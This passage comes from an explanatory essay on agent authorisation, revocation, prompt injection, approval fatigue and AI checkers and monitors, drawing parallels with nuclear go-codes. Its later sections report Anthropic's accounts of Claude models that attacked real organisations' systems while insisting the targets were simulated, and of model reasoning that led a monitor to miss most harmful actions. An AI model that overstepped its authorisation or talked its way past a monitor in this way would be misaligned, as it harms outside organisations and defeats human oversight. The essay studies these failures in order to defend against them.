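where reach means all the agents that a valid chain leads to, and the backslash means "leaving out". In words, these are the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none after it.

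Simpler methods can stop too many agents or too few. If the software stopped the records agent and everything below it, it would stop two agents that were still authorised. If a company stopped only the agents it ran, an agent at another company might continue after losing its only source of authority.

When someone withdraws several permissions at once, the software must process the withdrawals together. If someone withdraws both the scheduling and the billing permissions and the software processes each withdrawal separately, it treats the other permission as still in place each time and stops no agents. In randomly generated networks, processing withdrawals separately failed to stop at least one agent that should have stopped in about 21 per cent of cases.

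The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In the 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another valid permission, VERA always let it continue, while the method that stops everything below the withdrawn link always stopped it. VERA also rejected all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to make them. The repeated runs were the same by design, so the evidence is closer to 25 cases than 500. The researchers also wrote the workflows themselves.

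VERA works out which agents should stop but does not deliver the message, so a gateway that is cut off could still let a revoked agent act. Its rule also assumes that one permission is enough, but if a payment needs approval from two managers, losing either approval should stop it.

### Why a message from another agent is not proof

A sub-agent usually gets its task as text from its coordinator. The text may include a claim that the user approved the task, but a faulty coordinator can write that without the user's approval, and so can an attacker who hides instructions in something the agent reads (*prompt injection*). A SAC crew had to authenticate the go-code for itself rather than rely on another crew's word.

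The AI company Anthropic had to deal with this problem in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a sub-agent, the coordinator's instruction appears where the user's would, so every task looks fully authorised. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and it tries to delete branches from a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

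The user's request is plainly vague, but the coordinator could turn it into a list of 40 branches on the server and tell a sub-agent to delete them. Someone who saw only the sub-agent's instructions would see a clear order.

Anthropic therefore has a second AI model check a task as the coordinator hands it to a sub-agent, while the user's words are still available for comparison. This checker can refuse the handover. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it, but then it only adds a warning. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve something.

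Anthropic tried the checker on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user intended, and the checker let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A signed permission naming the exact action would reduce the guesswork, but someone would have to foresee that action.

The problem is harder between companies, because the receiving company usually cannot see what the original user asked for. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent sending a claim to an insurer's agent. If the insurer relied on the message alone, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name. More generally, Reid and colleagues point out that when agents work across organisations, no single organisation's controls reach all of them.

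### People who approve by habit

A signature can show that a person approved an action, but not that they read what they were approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often.

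If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the checker missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

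Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the checker the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The lower stakes could explain why they caught a low share of commands overall, but not why they caught fewer as a session went on.

A real go-code would have been far rarer than these requests. SAC never sent one in three decades of keeping bombers on alert, and a president would probably have faced the decision only once. If a developer sees 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, ten dangerous requests will appear over 100 working days. At the rates in the study, the developer would approve eight or nine of them, and the automatic checker would let through about one.

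Bomber crews often heard routine coded messages, which could have made them less alert too. But they did not have to decide anything when they heard those messages, and an order to attack looked different. In Claude Code, a harmless request can look much like a disastrous one.

People seem to pay more attention when the question is bigger. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, although they may dislike a plan without thinking it dangerous. Reid and colleagues, South and colleagues, and Ganesan would all ask people only about the riskier actions, but Ganesan accepts that approval fatigue could remain a problem.

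Authentication does not help with any of this, because a user who approves a dangerous action out of habit has still given a genuine approval, just as a president misled by a false alarm would have sent a genuine go-code.

### Outside controls and the agent's own willingness to stop

A check outside the agent, such as Khan's gate, does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The alternative is to rely on the agent to stop when it should, much as SAC relied on its crews.

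Anthropic examined four failures of that kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the simulation. After a closer look, it decided that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the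 evidence was unambiguous.

The other models behaved differently. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that the systems were real, but continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 showed that an agent willing to stop also needs a working way to do so. It tried to abandon its task, found that it could not, and then broke into outside systems.

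A model that can convince itself that its targets are fake, despite evidence that they are real, might also dismiss evidence that its permission has expired. SAC's rule left less room for such reasoning because crews without a go-code had to turn back whether or not they thought the launch was a test.

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no attempts at concealment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Experiments on whether models comply with shutdown have also had mixed results.

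Developers can train models to be more willing to stop. Anthropic found that training on tasks where the right response was to accept failure reduced the biased reasoning. It had left some of this training out of Mythos 5 and now considers that a mistake.

Outside controls can fail too. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also checked whether its monitoring would have caught them. One AI monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

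The checker in Claude Code would have refused 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's actions looked like a normal security exercise, which the checker was instructed to allow.

A signature check avoids this weakness because it does not weigh arguments. If the permission is missing or covers something else, the request fails, whatever the agent has concluded about its situation. But the check protects only services that require a signed permission, and it does not assess whether an authorised action is wise. An AI checker can assess that, but it can also be wrong. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods depend on features of today's models that may not last.

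Using both kinds of protection helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an outside check misses one dangerous action in 100, and the agent would go ahead with 30 in 100 without that check. If the failures are independent, about three dangerous actions in 1,000 get through. If the same misleading reasoning defeats both protections, as many as ten in 1,000 could get through.

The agent's disposition also affects what it does after a refusal. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack when the checker blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Claude Code stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without a user, the program shuts down.
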